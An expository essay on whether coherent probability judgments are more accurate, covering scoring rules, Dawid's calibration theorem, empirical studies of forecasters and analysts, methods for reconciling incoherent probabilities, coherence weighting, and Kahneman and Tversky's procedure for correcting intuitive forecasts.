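Whether consistency makes judgments more accurate depends largely on the scoring rule. Under a proper rule, people expect their best score when they state exactly what they believe. Someone who believes that the chance of rain is 0.6 expects a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.24 from saying 0.6, and 0.2425 from saying 0.65. Scoring by the unsquared distance from the truth is not proper, because the same person expects a penalty of 0.48 from saying 0.6, 0.47 from saying 0.65 and only 0.40 from saying 1.

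The theorem fails under this improper rule. The answers 0.60 and 0.30 score 0.7 if it rains and 1.3 if it stays dry, and no coherent pair beats them in both cases. The rule can even give incoherent answers a better score. If three horses have equal chances of winning a race, giving each of them 1/3 scores 4/3 whichever horse wins. Giving each of them 0 is incoherent, because one horse has to win, but it gets the better score of 1.

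Joyce's supporters reply that a rule like this doesn't measure the accuracy of beliefs, because it rewards people for holding more extreme beliefs than their evidence supports. But requiring a proper rule is somewhat circular. The calculation above gives rain a weight of 0.6 and no rain a weight of 0.4, so it assumes that the two probabilities sum to 1, which the forecaster who gives 0.6 and 0.3 does not accept.

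The argument also assumes that the total score is the sum of the scores for each event, but a weaker assumption is enough. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the result also holds for many proper rules that don't simply add up scores in this way.

A harder problem is that which coherent answers beat the forecaster's depends on how much errors about each event count. Suppose errors about rain count nine times as much as errors about no rain. The nearest coherent answers are then 0.61 and 0.39, and the pair 0.65 and 0.35 is no longer certain to be better. No coherent pair is certain to beat the forecaster's answers under both weightings. A forecaster who hasn't settled on a weighting can therefore see that the answers are faulty under either one, but has no single replacement that is certain to be better.

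The forecaster may also have good evidence for one of the answers. Suppose it has rained on 60% of a long series of similar days, so that 0.6 is the right probability for rain and only the 0.3 is wrong. The expected total is 0.490 for the original answers, 0.485 for 0.65 and 0.35, and 0.480 for 0.60 and 0.40. The best repair is therefore 0.60 and 0.40, which the theorem does not guarantee. Defenders can accept this, because their argument shows only that the original answers are defective, and choosing a replacement takes knowledge of the weather.

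Finally, making a large set of beliefs exactly coherent often takes more computation than anyone could carry out, as Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*. An expert with an hour to spare might improve a forecast more by reading the latest reports than by checking that the probabilities add up.

### Dawid's theorem

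Dawid proves in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who knows all the earlier results when making each forecast must be certain that they will be well calibrated in the long run. For example, if they give a probability of rain each evening for the next day, they must give a probability of 1 to the claim that, over a long enough series, it will rain on about 30% of the days for which they forecast 0.3.

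A coherent forecaster never expects to be wrong in a particular direction. If they gave a 30% chance of rain for tomorrow but thought it rained more often than that on such days, they would have given a higher forecast. They therefore expect each day's error to be zero on average, whatever has happened before, and such errors cancel out over a long series. This holds for any group of days, such as all the days after a wet day, as long as each day is chosen using only what the forecaster knew the evening before.

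A forecaster can be certain of being calibrated and still be wrong. Suppose a forecaster states a median for the next day's highest temperature every evening, and the temperature exceeds it on 80 of 100 days. A coherent forecaster has to regard these results as equivalent to 100 tosses of a fair coin, which would produce 80 or more heads less than once in a billion such series. Most people would conclude that the medians were too low.

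Dawid concludes that recalibration, the natural remedy for miscalibration, is incoherent if the forecaster already knew their record when making the forecast. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the days given a probability of 0.3, and a forecaster who knows this gives 0.3 for tomorrow. Changing that to 0.2 would give the same event two probabilities on the same information.

Coherent forecasters can still learn from experience, but only in ways that their initial beliefs allow. In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster believes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the other days, and initially considers all values of this chance equally likely. After r wet days out of n, the coherent forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2), so eight wet days out of ten give a forecast of 0.75.

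Suppose that half of all days are wet, but 80% of the days after a wet day are wet too. The forecasts will settle near 0.5, which matches the overall frequency but is too low for days after rain. The forecaster's initial beliefs gave this pattern a probability of zero, so the forecaster cannot raise that probability without becoming incoherent, however much rain data they see.

Dawid sees this as a weakness of coherence as a standard of rationality, and writes that his confidence in the theory's universal applicability "is shaken". Forecasters are often badly calibrated, and a sensible forecaster would not rule out being badly calibrated too. Ruling this out also conflicts with what Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that nobody should give zero probability to something that could happen.

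He left open whether some coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather did. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that this is impossible. In the proof, the weather depends on the forecast in such a way that the frequency of rain always differs from the probability the forecaster gives. For example, it rains on 80% of the days when the forecast is 0.3 and on 30% of the days when it is 0.7.

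Joseph Kadane replied in a comment published with Dawid's paper that coherence is a very mild requirement and was never meant to make beliefs fit the world. Someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will soon be proved wrong. Kadane also doubts that anyone could hold the beliefs that the theorem assumes. They would have to list everything they might ever learn, remember all of it, and decide in advance how each discovery would change each forecast. Real forecasters can only approximate this. On this view, a bad record may show that the approximation was poor, and correcting it does not violate coherence.

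*The calibration question* (1984) rejects the test itself, arguing that a long-run frequency is irrelevant to judging the probability of any single event. It proposes another definition of calibration that every coherent set of opinions satisfies. This removes the conflict, but it also makes calibration useless for finding external bias, since even the man with the lottery ticket would count as well calibrated.

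Dawid advises treating one's beliefs like a statistical forecasting system, which people use while it works and replace when its record is bad. He admits that this incoherent process isn't guaranteed to do better than a coherent one. But his theorem gives decision makers a good reason to have someone else check an expert's record, because a coherent expert will expect to be calibrated whether or not they are.

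### Early studies of coherent people

These arguments don't settle whether more coherent people tend to be more accurate in practice. Wright and colleagues describe two of their own experiments on the question. In one, from 1988, people who gave more coherent forecasts were not significantly better calibrated. Replacing participants' direct judgments about combinations of events with figures calculated from simpler probabilities did not improve calibration either.

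In the other study, from 1994, 35 university students forecast the later rounds of the 1989 World Snooker Championship. Self-rated experts gave more coherent probabilities that at least one of two events would happen than self-rated novices did. But a person's incoherence was again unrelated to how badly calibrated they were.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that such results are weak evidence against a link between coherence and accuracy. The samples were too small, since a study of 35 people would detect a true correlation of 0.3 only about four times in ten. In addition, errors in opposite directions added up in the measure of accuracy but cancelled out in the measure of coherence. Someone whose probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to 1.2 on one question and 0.8 on the next would have looked perfectly coherent.

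Zhu and colleagues reanalysed the snooker results, measuring accuracy by the number of winners predicted correctly. Accuracy had correlations of 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39 with three measures of coherence. However, the coherence and accuracy scores came from the same answers, which can produce a correlation on its own, because perfectly accurate probabilities are necessarily coherent. When Zhu and colleagues simulated people who answered at random, two of the three coherence measures still had correlations of about 0.2 with accuracy.

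This leaves one sound correlation, 0.39. Because it comes from only 35 people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.64. The correlation also doesn't contradict Wright and colleagues' finding, because a person can pick more winners than other people do without being better calibrated.

Another study found no link between coherence and accuracy (a correlation of −0.06) among 125 professional economists who answered questions about prostate cancer. Researchers measured accuracy by comparing the economists' estimates of a man's lifetime risk of getting the disease and of dying from it with figures from the medical literature (17.7% and 2.8%). They measured coherence using two other answers, the probability of cancer after a positive test and the probability of a positive test in someone with cancer. Given the information the economists had, the first should have been half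 the second.

However, four answers give little information about a person. Zhu and colleagues simulated the study with their Bayesian sampler, a model in which people who recall or imagine more cases are both more coherent and more accurate. The simulation predicted a correlation of only 0.09 between coherence and accuracy, which the study had about a 21% chance of detecting.

### A test with poker hands

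Zhu and colleagues' own test was larger, with 45 people who had never played poker, 37 occasional players and 186 experts recruited from an online forum for professionals. In Texas hold'em, the dealer turns up three cards that all the players share. Participants estimated how many of 1,000 such deals would have cards of three different suits, two suits or one suit. The correct answers are about 398, 551 and 52. They also answered similar questions about the cards' ranks and about sequences, and a set of questions with the same probabilities about coloured balls in an urn. They had at most a minute for each question, to discourage them from calculating.

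The three answers in each group should sum to 1,000, so Zhu and colleagues measured a person's incoherence by how far the sum was from 1,000. To avoid the problem with the snooker data, they compared coherence on one group of questions only with accuracy on another. Of the 90 correlations, 30 for each kind of player, 68 were significantly positive and none was significantly negative. The experts were also more coherent and more accurate than everyone else.

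Other measures of coherence gave weaker results. When Zhu and colleagues counted how often people rated a narrower event as more likely than a broader one that included it, the average correlation with accuracy was 0.14 for novices, 0.18 for occasional players and 0.24 for experts, and only the experts' correlation was clearly above zero. The experts may have been unusually keen, since only 306 of the 906 people who opened the online survey finished it.

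Knowledge of poker doesn't seem to explain the link. It appeared among novices too, and it hardly changed when Zhu and colleagues accounted for how often people had played in the past year. They suggest that some people have more mental capacity or try harder, and so consider more cases before answering. This would also explain why, in an earlier study, doctors with more expertise estimated heart risks more accurately but no more coherently. Learning facts can correct people's estimates without changing how many cases they consider.

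### Superforecasters

Poker probabilities follow from the make-up of the deck, unlike the chance of a war or an election result. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested whether people who had already proved accurate about world events were also coherent. They compared "superforecasters", drawn from the most accurate 2% of participants in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence agency, with regular forecasters from the same tournaments and with undergraduates. One survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and another, six months later, had 67, 90 and 186.

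Several questions required participants to combine probabilities. In one, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer will test positive, as will about 95 of the 990 without it. The probability of cancer after a positive test is therefore 8 out of 103, or about 8%. The table shows the share of correct answers to this question and some of the others.

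| Question | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer after a positive test | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| HIV after a positive test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Which of two urns a ball came from | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Which of two medical tests is more informative | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Whether to order a test that can't change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |

Superforecasters did better on every question in the table, though their lead over regular forecasters was not always statistically clear. In another task, choosing which evidence to collect, they were right 41% of the time, against 36% and 32% for the other two groups, but the differences could have been due to chance. Superforecasters who got the probability questions wrong were usually about as far off as others who did. Their advantage seems to have been that more of them knew or worked out the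 correct method.

Mellers and colleagues also combined three skills into a single score: coherence, interpreting words such as "likely" within a narrow range, and distinguishing clearly between "almost impossible" and "almost certain". The score's correlation with being a superforecaster was 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other. Because two of the three skills are about the meaning of words, these figures don't measure the correlation between coherence alone and accuracy. Coherence correlated with the other two skills at only 0.08 to 0.25.

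The comparison also can't show that coherence caused the accuracy. Superforecasters were more intelligent and more motivated than average forecasters, and they worked in teams, while the regular forecasters in the study worked alone and had no training in probability. The questions tested how well people handled probabilities that the researchers supplied, not whether their beliefs about politics were coherent.

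In *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) gave participants in three forecasting tournaments a questionnaire they had written on the rules of probability. People with higher scores made more accurate forecasts, and the questionnaire predicted accuracy better than any other personal characteristic they measured. But *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (2021), by the same researchers, reports that past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than anything else. A coherence test is therefore most useful for choosing among forecasters who have no record yet.

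### When coherence is a sign of knowledge

Collins and colleagues propose two reasons why coherence and accuracy can go together. In some tasks, such as the question about breast cancer, a person gets the right answer by following the laws of probability. In others, coherence is only a sign that the person knows the facts, which is why some analysts give more weight to coherent experts.

Their evidence for the second reason comes from an experiment in which 58 students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. For one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Some students saw the four statements together, and others saw them far apart, mixed in with statements on other topics.

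Coherence was a better sign of accuracy when the statements were far apart. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will judge all four statements coherently without remembering the earlier answers, while someone who is guessing will probably contradict themselves. When the statements are together, anyone can adjust their answers to be coherent. Even with the statements far apart, students' coherence on the other 59 topics predicted their accuracy only weakly. A student who was certain that Aldrin was first would also have been perfectly coherent.

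Making language models' forecasts more consistent also does not always make them more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found that some of their ten checks correlated above 0.9 with the models' Brier scores, but forcing a model to be more consistent did not improve its accuracy. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between consistency and accuracy across nine AI forecasters, and small gains from repairing their inconsistencies. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) improved the average Brier score by 2.8% by moving forecasts to a nearby consistent set, and by 9.3% when they trained a model to also use the reasoning behind each forecast. A language model without this training made the forecasts perfectly consistent but 4% less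 accurate.

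## Making inconsistent probabilities consistent

*Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)* (Brown and Lindley, 1978) describes an American defence official in the late 1970s who had to judge how many Soviet soldiers were under arms in Eastern Europe. The official could estimate this from the number of Soviet installations, from an extensive study made in March 1976 plus the growth since then, or from a reliable estimate for one sector of Poland and that sector's share of the total. The official assigned probabilities to the quantities in each calculation, but the calculations gave quite different probabilities for the total and supported different defence decisions.

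Reconciliation means replacing such conflicting probabilities with a coherent set. There are infinitely many coherent sets, and the laws of probability give no reason to prefer one over another. Brown and Lindley criticise two ways in which decision analysts avoid the choice. Some ask only as many questions as they need, so that no conflict can appear. Others replace a simple judgment with the result of a complex calculation, assuming that the calculation must be better. Brown and Lindley compare reconciliation to surveying, where extra bearings on an object help to locate it even though they never agree exactly.

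### The nearest coherent answers

Lindley and colleagues apply this idea to a single expert in what they call the internal approach. They treat each stated probability, q, as a reading of a coherent belief, π, with some random error, and look for the coherent beliefs that best explain the readings. Suppose the errors are independent, equally large on average and follow a bell curve, and the analyst has no strong opinion beforehand about what the expert believes. The best set is then approximately the one that requires the smallest total of squared changes, a method that statisticians call least squares:

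minimise (q₁ − π₁)² + (q₂ − π₂)² + …, where the π values obey the laws of probability

In one example, a man judged how likely he was to die of cancer, heart disease, a stroke, another natural cause, or an unnatural cause such as an accident. His five probabilities totalled 0.83, which is 0.17 short of 1. The sum of the squared changes is smallest when the 0.17 is split equally, so each probability rises by 0.17 / 5, or 0.034. Adding the whole 0.17 to one cause would also make the probabilities coherent, but the sum of the squared changes would be five times as large.

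Equal shares make sense only if the answers are equally reliable. The man gave an unnatural death a probability of 0.08, and raising it to 0.114 is a large change relative to its size. If the analyst measures the errors in log-odds instead, the five increases range from 0.01 to 0.06, and the smallest probabilities barely change. The analyst can also ask the expert for a range around each answer. Lindley and colleagues used the width of the range as a measure of the typical error, so an answer with a range twice as wide receives four times the correction.

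Least squares treats the errors as noise, but people's probabilities for the separate parts of an event tend to add up to too much, which is a systematic error. In Costello and Watts's model, for example, people sometimes misread their memories. Suppose someone remembers four outcomes happening in 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of cases, and misreads one case in ten. On average, they will state 0.66 for the first outcome and 0.18 for each of the others, for a total of 1.2. Least squares takes 0.05 off each answer, leaving 0.61 and three probabilities of 0.13. The three small answers improve, but the large one moves further from 0.7. An analyst who knew about the misreading could recover the right figures by subtracting 0.1 from each original answer and dividing by 0.8.

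### Extra questions as extra readings

An analyst can use coherence to measure a belief more precisely by asking about the same event in several ways. Lindley and colleagues imagine an expert who gives an American energy crisis in the next decade a probability of 0.7. The expert also gives a breakthrough in solar power a probability of 0.5, and puts the chance of a crisis at 0.5 with the breakthrough and 0.8 without it. These last three answers imply a 0.65 chance of a crisis (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5), which conflicts with the direct answer of 0.7.

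The 0.65 deserves more weight because it averages two judgments of the crisis, whose errors partly cancel. If all the errors are independent and equally large, and 0.5 is exactly right for the breakthrough, the variance of the 0.65 is half that of the 0.7. It therefore gets twice the weight:

(0.7 + 2 × 0.65) / 3 = 0.67

This equals the plain average of the expert's three judgments of the crisis, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. An average of three independent readings has a third of the variance of a single reading, so its precision (1 divided by the variance) is three times as high and its typical error is about 42% smaller.

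The errors are probably not independent, because the expert considers many of the same things in each judgment. An expert who overrates the danger of a war in the Middle East may set all three probabilities too high. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, half of each error's variance is common to all three answers, and averaging cannot reduce it. Averaging cuts the other half to a third, so the variance falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/3, or 0.67. The reconciled probability is still 0.67, but its precision rises by only 50%, and the typical error falls by only 18%.

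The difference grows as the analyst asks more questions. Dividing the future into ten equally likely conditions would make the reconciled answer 11 times as precise as the direct one if the errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.5, no number of conditions could double the precision. Lindley and colleagues expect the errors to be positively correlated in most applications, so the smaller gains are more realistic.

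It also helps to choose a condition whose probability the expert knows. For example, to judge whether a team will win a match, an analyst could ask the expert for its chances if it wins the toss and if it loses the toss. The probability of winning the toss is known to be 0.5, so it adds no error. In the energy example, if the probability of a solar breakthrough had an error as large as the others, the gain in precision would fall from 3 times to 2.7 times, even if all the errors were independent.

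All these gains are in measuring the expert's beliefs more exactly. If the expert is wrong about the energy market, extra questions won't correct the mistake.

### What an observer should conclude

Lindley and colleagues describe an external approach, in which an observer uses the expert's answers as evidence about the world. They compare it with the internal approach using an expert who gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.3, as the forecaster did for rain and no rain.

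The internal approach averages the two implied probabilities of rain, 0.6 and 0.7, in log-odds. Their log-odds are 0.41 and 0.85, which average to 0.63, or a probability of 0.65.

In the external approach, the observer considers how likely the forecaster would be to give these answers before a wet day and before a dry one. Suppose the observer starts with a 50% chance of rain and thinks the forecaster's beliefs, in log-odds, average +1 before wet days and −1 before dry ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The observer also thinks each stated answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The forecaster's two answers are then about 3.4 times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one, so the observer puts the chance of rain at 3.4 / 4.4, or 0.77.

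The figure of 0.65 estimates what the forecaster believes, while 0.77 is what the observer should believe after hearing the forecaster. They differ because the observer thinks this forecaster is too cautious. With other opinions about the forecaster, the same formula gives different results:

| Standard deviation of the forecaster's beliefs (log-odds) | Observer's opinion of the forecaster | Forecaster's reconciled belief | Observer's probability of rain |
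|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too cautious | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 1.41 | Well calibrated | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | Overconfident | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The external approach can therefore correct external bias as well as incoherence, while the internal approach leaves external bias in place. But an observer who misjudges the forecaster can make a good probability worse. For example, changing 0.65 to 0.77 introduces an error if the forecaster was already well calibrated.

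The observer's own opinion about the weather matters too. An observer who initially gave rain a 10% chance would raise it to only 28% after hearing the same two answers. The statistician Simon French objected that an observer's assessment of an expert may depend on the observer's own view of the event. For example, if the two have usually agreed in the past, they may rely on the same information, in which case the expert's answer should change the observer's mind less. Lindley and colleagues reply that their model partly allows for such agreement, and that spelling out the shared information might solve the problem.

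The external approach can also combine the answers of several experts, though Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023) observe in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* that analysts have rarely used it. Their version groups experts by the reasons they give and assumes that answers within a group are more closely related, so five experts who rely on the same study do not count as five independent sources. They tested it on 45 studies in a database at Delft University of Technology, scoring each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. Their method scored better than individual experts, equal weighting, and weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions.

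### Objections to reconciliation

Savage wanted a precise way to say which opinions a person feels surer of. Lindley and colleagues use error sizes for this, but someone has to supply them. They admit that correlations between errors are especially hard to judge. An analyst could ask an expert for a range for one probability, and then for how wide that range would be if another probability were known, but this may be too much to expect of the expert. Lindley and colleagues reply that the correlations have little effect on the reconciled probability. The analyst can ask for upper and lower limits on the correlations and report limits on its precision.

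Error sizes can also be based on how far each answer might shift if the expert thought about it for longer. An expert's probability that a coin will land heads will stay close to 0.5, but their probability that a drawing pin will land on its head may change a good deal. Brown and Lindley propose changing the stable answers least, though they acknowledge that they have not fully worked out the justification. A stable answer can also be wrong, as when the man who is convinced he will win the lottery gives the same 0.9 however long he thinks about it.

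The judgments about error sizes might also conflict with one another, so Lindley and colleagues assume that whoever does the reconciling is coherent. They answer the complaint that the method is too elaborate for a conflict as simple as 0.6 and 0.3 by pointing out that the reconciler can make these judgments once and use them for many problems.

An analyst could instead show the expert the conflict and ask them to think again. Lindley and colleagues accept that this would often work, but say that a model shows what information the expert needs and provides a rational procedure for using it. Nau agrees that the person who gave the answers should carefully reassess them. However, there may be too many constraints to keep in mind, so a computer can help by suggesting coherent sets of probabilities close to the original answers. It is probably safest to treat reconciled probabilities as suggestions,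 because the expert may know which answer is wrong. For example, if a forecaster gives 0.6 for rain and 0.3 for no rain, and the 0.6 comes from a long weather record, they should keep it and change the 0.3 to 0.4.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Nau's objection to Lindley and colleagues' method is practical. The analyst has to describe the expert's errors in detail, and the equations become hard to solve when conditional probabilities are involved. Nau suggests using linear programming to make the largest mismatch as small as possible, instead of minimising the sum of squares. For a simple list of events of which exactly one must happen, both methods give the same result. Nau also applied linear programming to the seven inconsistent probabilities that one of Lindley and colleagues' authors gave for another's cause of death:

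| Cause of death | Stated | Reconciled |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.33 | 0.343 |
| Cancer | 0.27 | 0.282 |
| Any other disease | 0.23 | 0.243 |
| Unnatural causes | 0.12 | 0.133 |
| Heart failure, if the death is natural | 0.41 | 0.395 |
| Cancer, if the death is natural | 0.31 | 0.325 |
| Any other disease, if the death is natural | 0.28 | 0.280 |

The new figures obey all the laws of probability, and no answer has changed by more than 0.015.

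Nau also shows how to work with experts who cannot settle on a single probability. The expert names the highest price at which they would buy a £1 ticket on an event, which is its lower probability, and the lowest price at which they would sell one, which is its upper probability. The resulting ranges are coherent if at least one coherent set of probabilities lies within all of them.

Checking the ranges against one another can make them narrower. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.55 to 0.70 for rain and 0.25 to 0.40 for no rain. The second range implies that the probability of rain is between 0.60 and 0.75. Only probabilities from 0.60 to 0.70 fit both ranges, so the range for rain shrinks by a third.

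If the forecaster had given 0.20 to 0.25 for no rain, the implied range for rain would be 0.75 to 0.80, which does not overlap with 0.55 to 0.70. A bettor could then buy a ticket on rain for 70p and one on no rain for 25p, and be certain to collect £1 for 95p. Linear programming can repair such ranges by finding the probabilities that violate the limits least, allowing more leeway on limits the expert is less confident in.

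With this method, the analyst doesn't have to assume that errors follow a bell curve, and the expert gives only two numbers for each event, both with a clear meaning as prices. But the resulting range may not settle the decision. If cancelling an outdoor event is worthwhile only when the chance of rain is above 0.65, the organizer can't tell from a range of 0.60 to 0.70 whether to cancel. Nau admits that lower and upper probabilities have not been popular, partly because they are harder to calculate with.

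### Adjusting the forecasts of large groups

Combined forecasts can be incoherent even when each person's forecasts are coherent. If one person's only forecast is a 0.6 probability of rain, and another's is a 0.6 probability of no rain, the group's probabilities sum to 1.2. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and two colleagues, 2008) covers groups whose members contradict themselves or skip questions. It again replaces the probabilities with the nearest coherent set. By the dominance theorem, this adjustment cannot increase the total squared error.

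*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) tested a fast version of this method on nearly half a million probabilities that about 16,000 people had given for events connected with the 2008 US presidential election. The adjusted forecasts were significantly more accurate when people who seemed more credible got more weight than when everyone got equal weight, and the computing time was about the same. All the forecasts concerned a single election, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

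### Giving coherent people more weight

One sign of credibility is a person's own coherence, which an analyst can measure without knowing any outcomes. The analyst finds the nearest coherent set for each person and measures its distance from the original answers, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common formula for the weight is:

weight = e^(−β × distance)

The number β controls how heavily the formula penalises incoherence, and a β of 0 gives everyone equal weight. Suppose one person gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to four events, exactly one of which must happen. Each probability has to fall by 0.05 to make the total 1, so the distance is 0.10, and with a β of 5 the person's weight is 0.61. If another person gives 0.5 to all four events, each probability has to fall to 0.25, so the distance is 0.5 and the weight is 0.08.

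The low weight for the second person is useful because people often say 0.5 when they have no idea. But if the only events are rain and no rain, answering 0.5 to both is coherent and earns full weight. The analyst can avoid this by asking for the probabilities of A, B, and "A or B", where A and B cannot both happen. Answering 0.5 to all three is incoherent, because the probability of "A or B" would have to be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

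Karvetski, Olson and colleagues tested this approach in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). They asked for extra probabilities, then used them to adjust each person's answers and decide how much weight to give that person. Together, adjustment and weighting made the results up to 30% more accurate than a plain average of the original forecasts.

Collins and colleagues reanalysed 58 students' answers about 60 topics, such as the first moon landing. To isolate the effect of weighting, they adjusted everyone's answers before comparing weighted averages with unweighted ones. Weighting reduced the average absolute error, the unsquared distance from the truth, by up to 21.4%.

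The gain would probably be smaller in a new study. The 21.4% was the best result from many combinations of formula, β and group size, in simulated groups of 100 drawn repeatedly from about 30 real students. The plain average was also easy to beat, because the statements were either true or false, so everyone's error on a given statement was in the same direction and averaging could not cancel any of it. People's coherence on the other 59 topics predicted their accuracy only weakly, and weighting them by it helped much less.

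Collins and colleagues found a larger gain, up to 38.0%, in four experiments with 2,858 people. Participants read about an imaginary island with two species of turtle that looked identical but differed in how often they carried certain genes. They received some probabilities and had to work out others, such as the chance that a turtle with a certain gene belonged to one of the species. The correct answers followed from the laws of probability, so people who reasoned coherently were bound to do well. The result is therefore weaker evidence about forecasts, which can't be worked out from those laws alone.

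These experiments also showed that the method can give too much weight to answers that are coherent but inaccurate. Four people answered 0.5 to every question, which happened to be coherent. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them, and when β was very high, that person could receive much of the weight, which made the average less accurate. An expert who is certain of something false can cause the same problem.

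In an earlier experiment, *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019) applied adjustment and several forms of weighting to probabilities that people stated directly and to probabilities derived from relative judgments, such as how many times more likely one event is than another.

### A trial with intelligence analysts

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested these methods on 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a person from an imaginary region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned 12 of the person's characteristics, such as age and languages, and how common each was in each tribe. They then gave the probability that the person belonged to each tribe.

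Mandel and colleagues calculated the correct answers as 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31, on the assumption that the characteristics were independent of one another within each tribe. The analysts' four probabilities summed to about 1.65 on average instead of 1. The table shows the average absolute error for their answers and for some comparisons:

| Answers | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers from 0 to 1 | 0.33 |
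| Random numbers, adjusted to be coherent | 0.21 |
| Individual analysts | 0.23 |
| Individual analysts, adjusted to be coherent | 0.15 |
| A probability of 0.25 for every tribe | 0.135 |
| Plain average of all 50 analysts, after adjustment | 0.09 |

Adjustment reduced the analysts' error by 35%, but it reduced the error of random numbers by about as much. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting totals that were far too high and did not depend on the analysts' knowledge. Even after adjustment, the typical analyst did slightly worse than someone who ignored all the evidence and gave every tribe a probability of 0.25.

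Averaging then reduced the error from 0.15 to 0.09, bringing the total reduction to 61%. The result was clearly better than giving every tribe 0.25, so the analysts' knowledge did matter at this stage. Most of the gain came from the first few analysts, and adding any single analyst after the third made no statistically clear difference.

Averaging would have achieved much less without the adjustment. The analysts' probabilities were too high by an average of about 0.16 per tribe, and averaging the probabilities of any number of people doesn't remove an error they share. The adjustment removes it by making the four probabilities sum to 1.

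Giving more weight to the more coherent analysts was slightly less accurate than weighting all analysts equally. This may be because an analyst could make the four probabilities sum to 1 without using the evidence well. On the turtle questions, by contrast, people had to combine the evidence correctly to be coherent, unless they answered 0.5 throughout.

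## Correcting a forecast with the record of similar cases

Reconciliation uses only the expert's own answers. If an expert is wrong about the world, the analyst needs evidence from elsewhere, such as what happened in similar cases. *Intuitive Prediction*, a report Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1977 and published in 1979, describes a procedure for using that evidence.

Singular information is the details of a case, and distributional information is the record of similar cases. A forecaster who works only from the details takes what psychologists now call the inside view, and one who treats the case as one of many takes the outside view.

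People rely mainly on singular information, even when it is poor. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) described a city where 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, and asked how likely it was that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was Blue. The median answer was 80%. A second group also learned that a witness had identified the cab as Green, and that the witness could tell the colours apart at night four times out of five. Their median answer was 20%, as if the number of cabs of each colour no longer mattered. In 100 such accidents, the witness would mistake 17 of the 85 Blue cabs for Green ones and correctly identify 12 of the 15 Green cabs. The probability that the cab was Blue is therefore 17 out of 29, or 59%.

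### Matching the forecast to the impression

People tend to forecast a value as extreme as their impression of the case. Kahneman and Tversky imagine an editor who says that only one recent book in twenty was more impressive than a new manuscript. The editor will probably predict sales in the top 5%, even while admitting that book sales are very hard to predict.

In one experiment, three groups predicted ten students' grade averages from the same percentile scores. The first group learned that the scores showed the students' rank by grades that year, so they only had to convert one scale into another. The second learned that the scores came from a test of mental concentration, and that results varied with sleep and mood. These scores were a weaker guide to grades, so the second group's predictions should have been closer to the average, but they were almost as spread out as the first group's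 (a standard deviation of 0.87 grade points, against 0.91). The third group learned that the scores came from a test of sense of humour. Their predictions were less spread out (0.69), but even that spread made sense only if the humour scores had a correlation above 0.7 with grades.

Forecasts should be less extreme than impressions because of regression to the mean. An exceptional result is usually partly due to luck, which is unlikely to be as extreme the next time. Firms that did unusually well last year will do less well this year on average, and firms that did badly will do better. Similarly, a manuscript that makes an exceptional impression will usually have less exceptional sales. The weaker the connection between impressions and sales, the closer the forecast should be to the average.

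### The five steps

Kahneman and Tversky's procedure uses both kinds of evidence. In their example, an expert forecasts the sales of a book:

1. The expert and the analyst choose a reference class, a group of similar past cases whose outcomes they know or can estimate.
2. They estimate the average for the class and how much the outcomes vary. Here, the average is 4,000 copies.
3. The expert makes an intuitive estimate for this book, which is 12,000 copies.
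4. The expert judges how predictable sales are. The measure is ρ (the Greek letter rho), the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if predictions are useless and 1 if they are perfect.
5. The analyst moves the intuitive estimate towards the class average.

If there is no record from which to calculate ρ, the analyst can ask how often the expert would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. The expert says 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so Kahneman and Tversky convert the answer to a scale from 0 to 1 by doubling it and subtracting 1, which gives 0.6. The corrected estimate is then:

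class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average) = 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

The analyst explains the calculation, and the expert decides whether to adopt the new figure, keep the old one or choose something in between.

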